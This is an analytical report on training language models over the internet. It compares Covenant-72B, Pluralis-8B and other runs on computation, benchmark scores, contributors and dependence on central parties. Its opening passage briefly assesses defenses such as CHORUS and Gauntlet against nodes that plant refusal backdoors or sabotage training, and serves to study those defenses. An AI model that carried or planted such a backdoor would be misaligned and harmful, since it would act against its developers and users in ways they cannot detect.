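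The nodes did not need to know the secret word, but both tests check specifically for refusals. A backdoor that made a model write insecure code, for example, would need different tests. The experiments adapted finished models, so they don't show that CHORUS would protect a model trained from scratch. CHORUS also requires an honest majority among each node's neighbours, and it made adaptation take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long.

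### Paying for checks or trusting the checker

The methods that need little computation depend on someone having authority over the others. Gauntlet needs only a few small tests per round, but the validator's scores determine which nodes shape the model and how much each one earns. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the list of accepted nodes came from whichever validator had deposited the most tokens. SENTINEL needs verifiers that everybody trusts, and Agora relies on Pluralis to admit nodes and average their weights. *Giskard* points out that in training with a central server, whoever runs the server controls the training objective and the rule for combining updates. That operator could exclude a saboteur or a contributor it dislikes.

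Gorbunov and colleagues' system has no trusted node, but it uses up to an eighth of its computing power for checks. Verde and CHORUS use far more, and an open network that needs three times as much computing may lose any price advantage it had over a data centre.

Arun and colleagues suggest using Verde for occasional audits, which would reduce the computing spent on checks. The saving would be limited, because nodes couldn't know which work the network would check and so would all have to use the slower software all the time. If the network audited 5 per cent of its work, the total with the 67 per cent slowdown would be about 1.75 times the computing of an unchecked run.

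## What have internet-trained models achieved so far?

Several projects have trained large language models on hardware with many owners. Covenant-72B was the largest model trained this way when it was released in March 2026, according to Lidin and colleagues, who led the run. It does about as well on standard tests as a model Meta released in 2023. The table compares it with the other main runs.

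| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Contributors | Minimum hardware per node | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | Up to 14 nodes at once | 8 H100 GPUs | Whitelisted |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Unclear | Unclear | Whitelisted |
| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning only | Formula does not apply | More than 800 nodes | Unclear | Permissionless for nodes generating attempts |
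| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 | 8 B200 GPUs | Permissionless |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 nodes from 176 operators | 1 GPU with 24 GB of memory | Permissionless, through a central service |

The Consilience figures describe the version that Lidin and colleagues tested. They considered the project still unfinished.

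### Estimating the computation

The FLOP column comes from a rule of thumb for the arithmetic in a training run:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass takes twice as many operations, for a total of six per parameter. For Covenant-72B, this gives 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations. For Pluralis-8B, it gives 6 × (8.6 × 10⁹) × (500 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.6 × 10²², about an eighteenth as many.

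Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10²² operations for Pluralis-8B, 19 per cent above the estimate. Most of the difference probably arises because the rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the others in the same text. A common allowance for attention is 12 operations per token, multiplied by the number of layers, the model's width and the text length in tokens. For Pluralis-8B, that is 12 × 32 × 5,120 × 4,096, or about 8 billion operations per token. Adding this to the 52 billion that the rule counts raises the total to about 3.0 × 10²². The same allowance adds less than 4 per cent for Covenant-72B, which trained on shorter texts and has far more parameters.

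The rule doesn't work for INTELLECT-2, because most of its nodes were generating text and Alibaba had already done the initial training.

### How good are the models?

Lidin and colleagues ran the same seven multiple-choice tests on three internet-trained models and several models trained in data centres. K2, a data-centre model from the LLM360 project, is close to Covenant-72B in both size and amount of training text, with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

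| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
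| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

The two older models, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, did poorly. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25 per cent. INTELLECT-1 scored only a little better than that, and Consilience did no better than guessing. On all seven tests, INTELLECT-1 also scored below Llama 2 7B, a smaller Meta model trained on twice as much text.

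Consilience used almost five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 and still scored lower on every test. An early version of K2, trained on 420 billion tokens, had used a little over half as much computation as Consilience, and Lidin and colleagues found that it also beat Consilience on all seven tests. Decentralization may not be the cause, because Consilience's training text included a large multilingual collection and a lot of computer code, neither of which helps much with English quiz questions.

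Covenant-72B is much better than both. It beat Llama 2 70B by 1.5 points on MMLU and 1.3 on ARC-Easy, but trailed it by 0.6 to 5.4 points on the other five tests. It beat K2 on three tests and trailed it on four. By the 6ND estimate, Llama 2 70B took 8.4 × 10²³ operations to train, so Covenant-72B came close to its scores with 57 per cent of the computation.

This doesn't mean that the network trained more efficiently than Meta's data centre, because better text can raise scores by itself. Most of Covenant-72B's text came from DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages published in 2024, a year after Llama 2. The run also ended with about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, including instructions, mathematics and code. That material slightly lowered results on some of the simpler tests and raised them on harder ones, which may help explain why the model did well on MMLU and less well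 on tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are "not fully controlled" and suspect that data and training recipes account for most of the differences. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same text in a data centre.

The comparison with Llama 2 also makes the result sound more impressive than it is, since Meta's model was almost three years old by then. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes Covenant-72B in his newsletter *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) as a standard model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but that seems "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

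Results for a chat version were also mixed. The Covenant team made it by training the finished model, separately from the network run, on another 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and worked examples. The chat model followed instructions better than K2's chat version (64.7 per cent against 45.5) and solved more competition mathematics problems (26.3 against 19.1). But it did worse on school mathematics (63.9 against 79.0), and it scored below both K2 and Llama 2 70B on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

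### How well did the Covenant network run?

The engineering results are stronger than the test scores. Covenant's nodes spent 94.5 per cent of each round in the computing phase, while INTELLECT-1's nodes spent about 82 per cent, though its model was a seventh of the size. INTELLECT-1 trained for 38 minutes at a time and then needed more than eight minutes to synchronize.

Covenant's nodes exchanged data for 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, which probably required faster connections than Lidin and colleagues suggest in their report on the run. They give the 70-second figure for nodes limited to 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. But each node's message was about 2 gigabytes, which takes nearly two and a half minutes to send at 110 Mb/s. Downloading 17 such messages, the average number per round, would take about nine minutes at 500 Mb/s. Either the nodes had much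 faster connections or the limits applied to each of a node's eight GPUs separately.

The 94.5 per cent also measures time rather than how much of the chips' capacity was used. In each 20-minute window, a node processed 30 batches of 192 texts of 2,048 tokens each. By the 6ND rule, that is about 530 trillion operations per second for each of its eight GPUs. NVIDIA rates the B200 at about 2,250 trillion for this kind of arithmetic, so the nodes used a little under a quarter of their rated capacity. Data centres don't reach full capacity either, but the gap leaves room for improvements unrelated to the internet connection.

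Outsiders could join the run without permission, but the organisers still had to watch it and decide what to change as it went along. Too few nodes took part to process the planned amount of text in the planned number of steps, so about halfway through the organisers lengthened the schedule by holding the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps. Later the loss stopped improving, and they cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped.

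Covenant-72B shows that people who don't know or trust each other can train a usable 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

### INTELLECT-2's disappointing result

INTELLECT-2 showed that hundreds of nodes could supply attempts for reinforcement learning. But its finished model appeared to underperform QwQ-32B, the model it started from, and nobody has established why.

One possible explanation is that Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning, which may have left little to gain from more of it. Training on mathematics and programming could also have weakened the model's other abilities. Decentralization may also have contributed, because nodes generated some attempts with out-of-date versions of the model, though developers use this method in data centres too. Someone would have to repeat the training from the same starting model on a single cluster to tell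 these explanations apart.

### Pluralis-8B's smaller machines

The Pluralis-8B training run tested whether machines too small to hold a model could train it together. This was a harder test than Covenant-72B's, although Pluralis-8B is a much smaller model. The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and processed 500 billion tokens. Avraham and colleagues published the results in July.

They measured efficiency as the number of tokens processed for each trillion operations that the GPUs could in theory perform. The network processed 4.2. A published benchmark for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, implies about 6.7 on a cluster of H100s, so the network needed about 1.6 times as much rated chip capacity to train at the same speed.

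Some of that loss was deliberate, because Pluralis kept more machines than it needed in the five middle stages, where the contributors worked, so that departures would not slow the whole chain. GPUs in those stages were busy only 42 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with more than 80 per cent in the first and last stages. A network with more reliable contributors could keep fewer spares.

Faster chips did not always do more work. Nodes with L40S cards completed an average of 108 pieces of text a minute, while nodes with the RTX PRO 6000, which is rated about 40 per cent faster, completed 95. Nodes with the longest network delays completed about 40 per cent fewer than those with the shortest, though the nodes with long delays also tended to have weaker cards.

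Avraham and colleagues tested whether the network harmed the model by training a reference model on a dedicated cluster with the same data, restricted layers and weight-averaging method. This is a much better comparison than Covenant's because it isolates the effect of unreliable and unequal machines. The reference model's loss was lower by what the researchers call "a small margin". However, the reference run stopped after 27,000 steps while the main run continued to 60,000, so the comparison covers less than half of the main run. The DiLoCo experiments showed that even a small gap in loss can take much more computation to close.

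Pluralis-8B finished with a loss of 2.41, which is a poor guide to how useful the model is. Loss depends on the text and on how the software divides it into tokens, so it can't be compared directly with the loss of a model from another project. Avraham and colleagues did not set out to build a leading model and judged the run by its training loss. They also stopped the run early, after 39 per cent of a learning-rate schedule of 154,900 steps, which was enough for about 1.3 trillion tokens. Models usually improve further as the learning rate falls towards the end of such a schedule.

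### Larger plans and smaller projects

After the Covenant team left Subnet 3, the part of the Bittensor network that had hosted its run, the remaining developers announced a far larger run. In TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*, Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves promises to "train 1 Trillion" parameters. The first model on the relaunched subnet, in April 2026, had 0.9 billion parameters. BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells services to blockchain developers, reported in *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* that the trillion-parameter run would take place in May.

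*Teutonic-I 10B*, the model that Subnet 3 completed that summer, was less than a hundredth of that size. Despite its name, it has 8.6 billion parameters, according to Dendrite Holdings' model card. It came out of a 70-day competition that ended on 10 August. Anyone could download the current best model, train it further however they liked and submit the result as a challenger. The network then measured both models' loss on the same texts. For the challenger to win, its loss had to be lower by more than 0.0015, with a wide allowance for chance. The next challengers started from the winner.

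This is closer to a relay than to a joint training run. Contributors don't exchange gradients, so a slow connection matters much less, but each has to train the whole model alone. The method also wastes work. Challengers won 203 of the competition's 2,163 contests, so more than nine in ten submissions added nothing to the model.

Teutonic-I's reported scores are surprisingly high. Its 75.3 per cent on MMLU beats Covenant-72B's 67.1, though it has less than an eighth as many parameters. The scores need more support before anyone relies on them, because nobody has reproduced them independently and Dendrite Holdings does not name the training datasets or say whether anyone checked them for test questions. Contributors chose their own training material, so one of them could have included such questions, even by accident. The result may be genuine, since good data can make up for a lot of size,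 but the model card doesn't contain enough information to tell.

Subnet 3 planned a larger model next. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a model card posted by greyAll, describes a model of 110 billion parameters that still had random weights in late August 2026. The model is divided into experts and uses about 7.3 billion parameters for each token, so training it would take about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as training Covenant-72B.

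Hobbyists are trying the idea at a much smaller scale. CrowdGPT, a community project, released its first model in 2026 for volunteers to train together on their own computers. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* page lists the model's size as about 657 million parameters in one place and 502 million in another, both less than a hundredth of Covenant-72B's. The project released the model with random weights as a starting point, so this release can't yet write coherent text and offers no evidence about quality.

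### Who took part?

Covenant-72B was open to anyone with the specified hardware, eight B200 GPUs per node, but few people have it. Eight H100s, which are older and slower, would cost more than $270,000 at their 2022 price. Participants could rent B200s, but that still takes a substantial budget. An average of 16.9 nodes, or about 135 GPUs, contributed to each round.

The count of at least 70 participants is also uncertain. Lidin and colleagues counted registrations on the blockchain and call the total a lower bound because a registration can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several registrations, so the number of independent people or companies that took part could be higher or lower than 70.

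Pluralis-8B had a broader group of contributors. Avraham and colleagues thank 176 operators, many of whom they don't know personally. More people wanted to join than the run could take, because Pluralis allowed only about 60 contributed nodes at a time. Requests came from 612 internet addresses, and 404 of those never got a place. For the rest, the wait was typically about six hours.

Many of its contributors' machines were probably servers in data centres or offices. Only 55 per cent of the nodes had consumer GPUs (the RTX 4090 and 5090), and the rest had professional or data-centre cards. The median node had 504 gigabytes of RAM, perhaps 15 to 30 times as much as an ordinary home computer, and a download speed of 703 Mb/s. During the run, the RTX 4090's share of connected nodes fell from about 32 per cent to 9 per cent, and by late June the most common card was the L40S, which is made for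 data centres.

Pluralis itself supplied much of the computing power. It ran the first 5,000 steps alone. After opening the run to the public, it kept 24 machines in the first and last stages and another 20 in the middle stages, alongside about 60 from contributors. Those 24 machines accounted for 30 per cent of the network's rated capacity. If the other 20 used the same type of GPU, Pluralis provided about 56 per cent of the total.

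## Can smaller participants reach the frontier this way?

Covenant-72B scored about as well as a 2023 model trained in a data centre, so the best models trained over the internet are roughly three years behind the frontier. Whether they can catch up depends largely on how much computing power their networks can gather.

### A moving target

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier runs such as xAI's Grok 4. But the computation used in internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that used in frontier runs was growing about fivefold a year.

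If both trends hold, the gap shrinks by a factor of 20/5 = 4 every year, and a gap of G closes in

t = ln G / ln 4 years

If the gap shrinks fourfold a year, a 1,000-fold gap takes 5.0 years to close. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which implies a gap of 4^5.5, or about 2,000-fold. The difference probably comes from rounding. By Epoch AI's figures, Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 1,700 times as many as Consilience, and a gap of that size takes 5.4 years to close. If these trends continue, internet runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

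The gap has probably widened since then. Covenant-72B, which appears to be the largest completed internet run so far, used less than twice as much computation as Consilience. Growth of 20-fold a year would give a 4.5-fold increase in six months. If frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest now take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, 10,000 times as many as Covenant-72B. A rougher estimate based on data centre capacity gives a similar gap. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Atlanta site, one of the largest data centres of late 2025, can do about 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second. In 100 days it could do 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations, or 5,400 times Covenant-72B's total.

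Starting from a 10,000-fold gap in December 2026, internet runs would take 6.6 years to catch up, even if they returned to 20-fold growth immediately. At tenfold growth they would take more than 13 years, and at fivefold growth they would never catch up.

Epoch AI may also have overestimated the useful output of the network that trained Covenant-72B. Its estimate was 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times less than the Atlanta site's output. The speeds and node counts that Lidin and colleagues later published imply only about 7 × 10¹⁶, more than 4,000 times less than Atlanta's. Epoch AI may have used the chips' maximum speed rather than the speed they reached in training.

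### Could a network gather enough chips?

Epoch AI compared training networks with two older projects to estimate how large they might become. The first was Folding@home, the volunteer protein-simulation project. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the world's 500 leading supercomputers combined at the time. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), that comes to

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

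This is over 40 times Covenant-72B's total and similar to the runs that produced GPT-4 and Llama 3, but far below today's frontier. The estimate is also generous, because it assumes that the peak lasts for the whole run and that no capacity is wasted. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) puts the peak at 1.2 × 10¹⁸ and describes it as temporary, with normal capacity much lower.

The second comparison is Bitcoin, which pays its contributors. Its miners run computers that compete to add entries to a shared ledger, and the winners receive new coins. Epoch AI values their equipment and sites at about $30 billion, roughly the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Such a data centre could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which was a frontier-scale run at the end of 2025.

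Long, the founder of Pluralis, makes a stronger claim from the same example. Bitcoin mining drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, which Long calls two orders of magnitude more than the largest pools of computing under one owner. But mining machines cost much less for the power they use. Epoch AI's figures work out at about $2 million per megawatt, compared with about $38 million for the AI data centres described earlier. Bitcoin does show how much money a network can attract, but its mining chips can't train models. A Bitcoin network can also check a miner's answer almost instantly, whereas a training network has to spend computing power on checks or trust somebody.

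The third comparison is with all the AI chips in the world, equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The largest sites had about 300,000, less than 2 per cent of the total. A network can't draw on most of the world's chips, because five companies own 71 per cent of them. That leaves about 4.6 million for everyone else. Matching a 300,000-chip site would take 7 per cent of these, or about 40 per cent if training across thousands of nodes needed six times as much computation, as in Epoch AI's naive projection. Epoch AI suggests that a significant fraction of the world's chips could be idle for long periods, but many of the remaining owners already have paying customers, since demand for AI computing exceeds supply.

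From the Folding@home and Bitcoin examples, Epoch AI concludes that training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. Combined with longer runs, this would allow 50 to 5,000 times as much computation per run. Epoch AI says current growth could last another three to six years, but this seems too long. At 20-fold growth a year, computation per run would reach the 50-fold limit in 1.3 years and the 5,000-fold limit in 2.8. Even in the best case, growth would stall well before the catch-up date. This is the main reason to agree with Epoch AI that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

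Growth in frontier training compute may also slow. If it continued at fivefold a year until mid-2031, a frontier training run would use about 3.5 × 10³⁰ operations. That is 70 times what Epoch AI estimates a ten-gigawatt cluster of current chips could do in 100 days, and no company has a cluster of that size. If frontier runs stopped growing at what such a cluster could do, a Bitcoin-sized network would still fall short by a factor of 17, though better chips would increase the capacity of both.

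### Other obstacles

Even with enough chips, a network would need more compute than a data centre to produce an equally good model, because DiLoCo becomes less efficient as nodes are added. The network would also need compute for the experiments that developers use to decide what to train. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so a network with only enough compute for the final run could not do most of this work.

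Data and skilled staff are harder to pool than chips. After pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, developers need tasks that teach it to do useful work and reliable ways to score the results. Experts often have to write both. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown of Prime Intellect describes high-quality human data as one of the bottlenecks that is hard to scale. Reinforcement learning gets more out of a small amount of this data but requires more computing.

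Scoring also takes specialised engineering that volunteers with spare GPUs don't supply. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-3* that Prime Intellect ran more than 4,000 isolated test environments at once to train the model of that name on programming problems. For software repair tasks, the company stored over 20,000 ready-made copies of programming projects.

Large companies can also use whatever methods the networks invent. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a ten-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would be near gas power plants with spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre would connect them. Processing each batch would take about 4.8 seconds and exchanging gradients about 0.22 seconds, so the run would slow by at most 5 per cent. The fibre and switches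 would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centres' construction cost.

That calculation assumes ordinary synchronization after every batch. With DiLoCo, the same company could use far cheaper links. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large campus if they can get enough power for it, because separate sites require more permits and add points of failure. But because the leading companies can split training across sites, a local power shortage probably won't delay them long enough for a volunteer network to overtake them.

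### Idle hardware and shared ownership

Supporters of decentralized training argue that home hardware need not be more expensive to use. Long points out that machines in separate buildings need no dedicated cooling, which typically makes up about 40 per cent of a data centre's operating costs. Owners could also put small machines next to cheap sources of power, such as plants that burn landfill gas. And if people bought their computers for other purposes, the time each one spends idle while waiting for data matters less.

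These savings are real, but they have to make up for a large difference in efficiency. Long compares the H100 with Apple's M3 Max laptop chip, which has more memory and draws a seventh of the power but reads its memory about eight times more slowly. Long also accepts that collections of small machines may do less arithmetic per watt. The contributors to Pluralis-8B moved from gaming cards towards data-centre cards as the run went on.

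Long thinks price is secondary because customers pay for the best model, so a network that could train a larger model than any company could recover its higher costs from sales. This only works if the network can gather more chips than a company, and the largest run so far has used about 135 GPUs at a time. Long also expects small networks to be useful in the meantime, by training specialised models that attract more contributors. That is more plausible, since it doesn't require beating the leading companies first.

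Shared ownership is meant to attract contributors. When Prime Intellect launched its platform in 2024, one of its investors promised "tokenized ownership", according to TMCnet (2024). People who supplied computing power would hold digital tokens entitling them to a share in the resulting model. A researcher without cash could then pay for a training run with a share of the model's future income.

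The tokens have value only if people expect the model to earn money, and it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download. Pluralis therefore keeps the weights split across the network so that users have to pay. This gives contributors a better reason to take part, but outsiders lose the free copy that attracted many of them to the project.

### Data that cannot leave its owner

Some supporters hope networks will attract data that the leading companies can't get. A hospital may have a legal duty to keep patient records on its own computers, and a manufacturer may refuse to show its designs to a potential competitor. Because DiLoCo's nodes exchange only changes to the model, several such owners could train a model together without giving each other their data.

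Private data can make a model much more useful. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes C3 AI, a software company whose internal programming system doesn't appear in public training data. When models could only look things up in the company's documents, they passed 11 per cent of its coding tests. Giving frontier models agents and tools raised this to around 60 per cent, but answers took about two minutes because the models had never learned how the system worked.

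A company with plenty of its own data doesn't need a network, however. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and financial information, further trained an open-weight model on its own material. A network would help most when each owner has too little data, as with 30 hospitals that each treat a few dozen patients with the same rare disease.

Keeping records within each hospital doesn't make them completely safe. Changes to a model can reveal something about the text used to produce them, and the usual protection, adding random noise, tends to make the model worse. Privacy also conflicts with the checks that open networks rely on, because Gauntlet's loss tests and Gorbunov and colleagues' repeated calculations both need access to the training data. Hospitals would probably need a whitelisted network that admits only partners they already trust.

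The large runs so far have done little to test this argument. Covenant-72B, for example, trained mostly on public web pages.

### Prime Intellect's change of course

Prime Intellect set out to pool the world's spare computers. In April 2024 it raised $5.5 million for a platform where researchers could build open models together on surplus hardware, as Rowe (2024) reported in Fortune. It trained INTELLECT-1 later that year, and presented the run as proof that "globally-distributed training can match centralized efficiency" (*$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack*, 2025). When it released INTELLECT-2, the company argued that reinforcement learning suited decentralized networks even better than pretraining did.

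Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster. The model, released in November 2025, has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion for each token. Training took two months on 512 NVIDIA H200 GPUs with 400 Gb/s links between machines. Senghaas and colleagues explain that the slowest exchanges limit the speed of the whole system, so they tested the network before every run and removed machines with faulty connections.

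INTELLECT-3 started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and outscored Z.ai's own finished version on all six tests reported. It scored 88.0 per cent against 82.0 on a mathematics competition and 69.3 against 61.5 on programming problems, but only 74.4 against 73.3 on advanced science questions. INTELLECT-2 had shown no such improvement over its starting model. The central cluster may not explain the difference, because INTELLECT-3 was also trained on a large collection of worked solutions, many generated by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

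Prime Intellect could probably have spread part of this work over several sites. During reinforcement learning, 44 of the 60 machines in use only generated attempts at problems. They didn't need to communicate with each other, but each had to get new versions of the model, which came out about every 25 minutes. At 16 bits per parameter, each version is 212 gigabytes, so a machine would need a connection of about 1.1 Gb/s to download them all. Most homes don't have a connection that fast, but it is ordinary for a data centre. Epoch AI expects the run's success to lead to larger decentralized ones.

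The company has since built its business around helping other firms train models. It opened a managed training service called Lab to all customers in May 2026, according to Sacra's *Prime Intellect*, and also rents out GPUs from many suppliers. In July it raised $130 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to Axios' *Pro Rata Premium First Look* (2026). By then it had more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue.

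Prime Intellect's explanation is that reinforcement learning (RL) has changed who can build advanced AI. In *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, it argues that pretraining concentrated the frontier in a few laboratories and that "RL breaks that open", because a company can now train a model on its own product. Co-founder Johannes Hagemann told Sequoia Capital that some large firms may have nobody who can debug a GPU cluster, so Prime Intellect does that for them. He called large-scale pretraining "where our history is coming from".

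These reasons concern what customers want, not a failure of internet training. Customers with a product to improve would rather rent a reliable cluster than wait for volunteers. The July announcement promises "ever-larger compute clusters" and doesn't mention pooling volunteers' hardware. Prime Intellect's idea of access has also changed. In 2024 it wanted people to combine their computers and own the result together, but each customer now pays to train its own model.

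Adapting an existing model is much cheaper than building a frontier model. Prime Intellect co-founder Vincent Weisser said a company can adapt a model to its field for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to TBPN Digest's summary of a December 2025 interview. One customer, the finance company Ramp, trained a 35-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect says beat Anthropic's Opus at finding answers in spreadsheets. Prime Intellect sells training, so it has an interest in promoting such results. It is still believable that a small model beat a much larger one at a single narrow task, though this doesn't give Ramp a general model at the frontier.

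### Public machines and open laboratories

Smaller developers can also train large models on a central cluster if somebody else provides it. EUROPA, a consortium of the AI company Domyn and two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, won access to public supercomputers through a European Union competition. Its task is to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters that supports all 24 official EU languages.

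*Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes the consortium's tests on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany that hundreds of research projects share. The test model had 952 billion parameters and used 33 billion of them for each token. One copy filled 384 GPUs. At first each GPU processed only 90 tokens per second, because JUPITER is designed for general science and the links between its machines are slow compared with those inside them. The consortium raised this to about 1,300 tokens per second by cutting traffic between machines and freeing GPU memory.

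At that speed, one copy processes about 500,000 tokens per second and would take about 230 days to process 10 trillion. Several copies running in parallel would be faster, if the consortium can get the machine time. In November 2026 the consortium had results from these speed tests but no finished model, so it's too early to say how good the model will be.

Stanford University's Marin project also uses a central cluster but opens the whole process to outsiders. In August 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, on 18.75 trillion tokens. Marin planned to use 792 GPUs in 11 NVIDIA racks for about three months. The run would take 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than five times as many as Covenant-72B took. Grok 4 took nearly 200 times as many as Marin's run would.

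Marin publishes its code, data and training charts as the work proceeds, including failed experiments. Outsiders can review proposed experiments before they start and suggest changes to the code. Before the main run, the team trained a series of much smaller models, using about 1 per cent of the planned computation, to predict how the loss should fall and catch problems early. The gradients sometimes grew dangerously large in these tests, so the team added a correction. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) notes that research groups that could never afford to repeat the full run can still apply such lessons to their own models.

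### Starting from published weights

The cheapest way to get a capable model is to download one. Several large developers published new weights in late 2026, including the French company Mistral (Large 4, with a trillion parameters, in October) and Amazon (Ergo, in December). The Chinese Kimi models also have open weights. These models trail the frontier by much less than Covenant-72B does.

People who download the weights can study the model, run it on their own hardware or train it further, as Prime Intellect did with Z.ai's. Further training has limits. When Thomson Reuters tried simple adjustments to commercial models, the models improved at the intended tasks but got worse at others, so the company moved on to longer training of an open model. Running a trillion-parameter model also takes expensive hardware, so many users will still rent access to it.

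Each route gives different people access to different things:

| Route | Who gains access | What they gain | What they still depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet training network | Owners of suitable hardware, and everyone else if the weights are open | A part in training, and sometimes a share of the income | An organiser and enough other contributors |
| Public supercomputer | Research groups chosen by a public body | Months on a cluster they could not afford | Public funding and a place in the queue |
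| Open laboratory, such as Marin | Anyone with the skill to follow the work | Data, code, records of failures and a chance to suggest changes | Hardware of their own to act on it |
| Published weights | Anyone who can run or rent the model | A capable model to use, study and adapt | A developer willing to publish the next one |
| Managed training service | Paying customers | A model adapted to their work without their own specialists | The provider, and usually published weights |

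Epoch AI suggests that decentralized networks could produce larger open models than would otherwise exist. In 2026 companies were publishing better models than any network had trained, so a network's model would matter most if those companies stopped publishing theirs.

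## Does decentralized training end dependence on a single party?

People who join a training network to avoid relying on a cloud company still rely on other parties. A run needs chips, somewhere to put them, storage, rules for admitting participants and checking their work, software that somebody maintains and, often, a way to pay people. Whoever controls one of these may be able to stop the run or exclude a participant. The table shows who could do so in the two main runs of 2026.

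| Layer | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | NVIDIA, the only maker of the B200 | NVIDIA, and Pluralis, which chose the permitted models |
| Hosting | Contributors and any cloud companies they rented from | The same for the middle stages, Pluralis for the first and last |
| Storage | Cloudflare | Pluralis and its cloud storage provider |
| Admission | Bittensor | Pluralis |
| Validation | The validator that scored updates | Pluralis |
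| Software updates | Covenant AI for the training code, three key holders for the blockchain | Pluralis |
| Rewards | Bittensor and the market for its tokens | Pluralis, which keeps the record of contributions |
| Final weights | Anyone who downloads them | Pluralis |

How much each of these dependences matters depends on how easily the participants could find a replacement.

### Chips and storage in the Covenant run

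Every Covenant-72B node needed at least eight B200 GPUs, so NVIDIA's supply and US export rules partly determined who could take part. A contributor who rented the chips could also lose them if the cloud company ended the contract. Losing one contributor did the run little harm, however, because Lidin and colleagues set up the system to have slightly more nodes taking part than the run could use, so another could quickly fill a gap.

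All the contributors depended on Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to exchange updates. Each node uploaded its update to its own Cloudflare storage space and shared the credentials needed to read it. The nodes then downloaded the updates that Gauntlet's validator had chosen. Exchanging updates this way, rather than directly, let contributors upload at different times and saved them from having to accept connections from strangers. But if Cloudflare had failed or closed the accounts, the nodes couldn't have combined their work.

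Other companies sell similar storage, so the network could have switched providers, but the new one would have needed a lot of capacity. When 17 nodes each download the other 16 nodes' messages, at about 2 gigabytes per message, the total is more than 500 gigabytes every 21 minutes.

Bittensor, the blockchain that registered and paid the participants, would have been much harder to replace. A new network could copy its software but would also have to persuade people to buy a new token.

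### The April 2026 dispute

Bittensor consists of many subnets, each of which pays people for a particular kind of work. The network creates new tokens, called emissions, and shares them among the subnets. Each subnet also has its own token, called alpha, which people buy with TAO, the network's main token. Trading in a subnet's alpha affects its share of emissions, so a large sale can reduce what the subnet receives.

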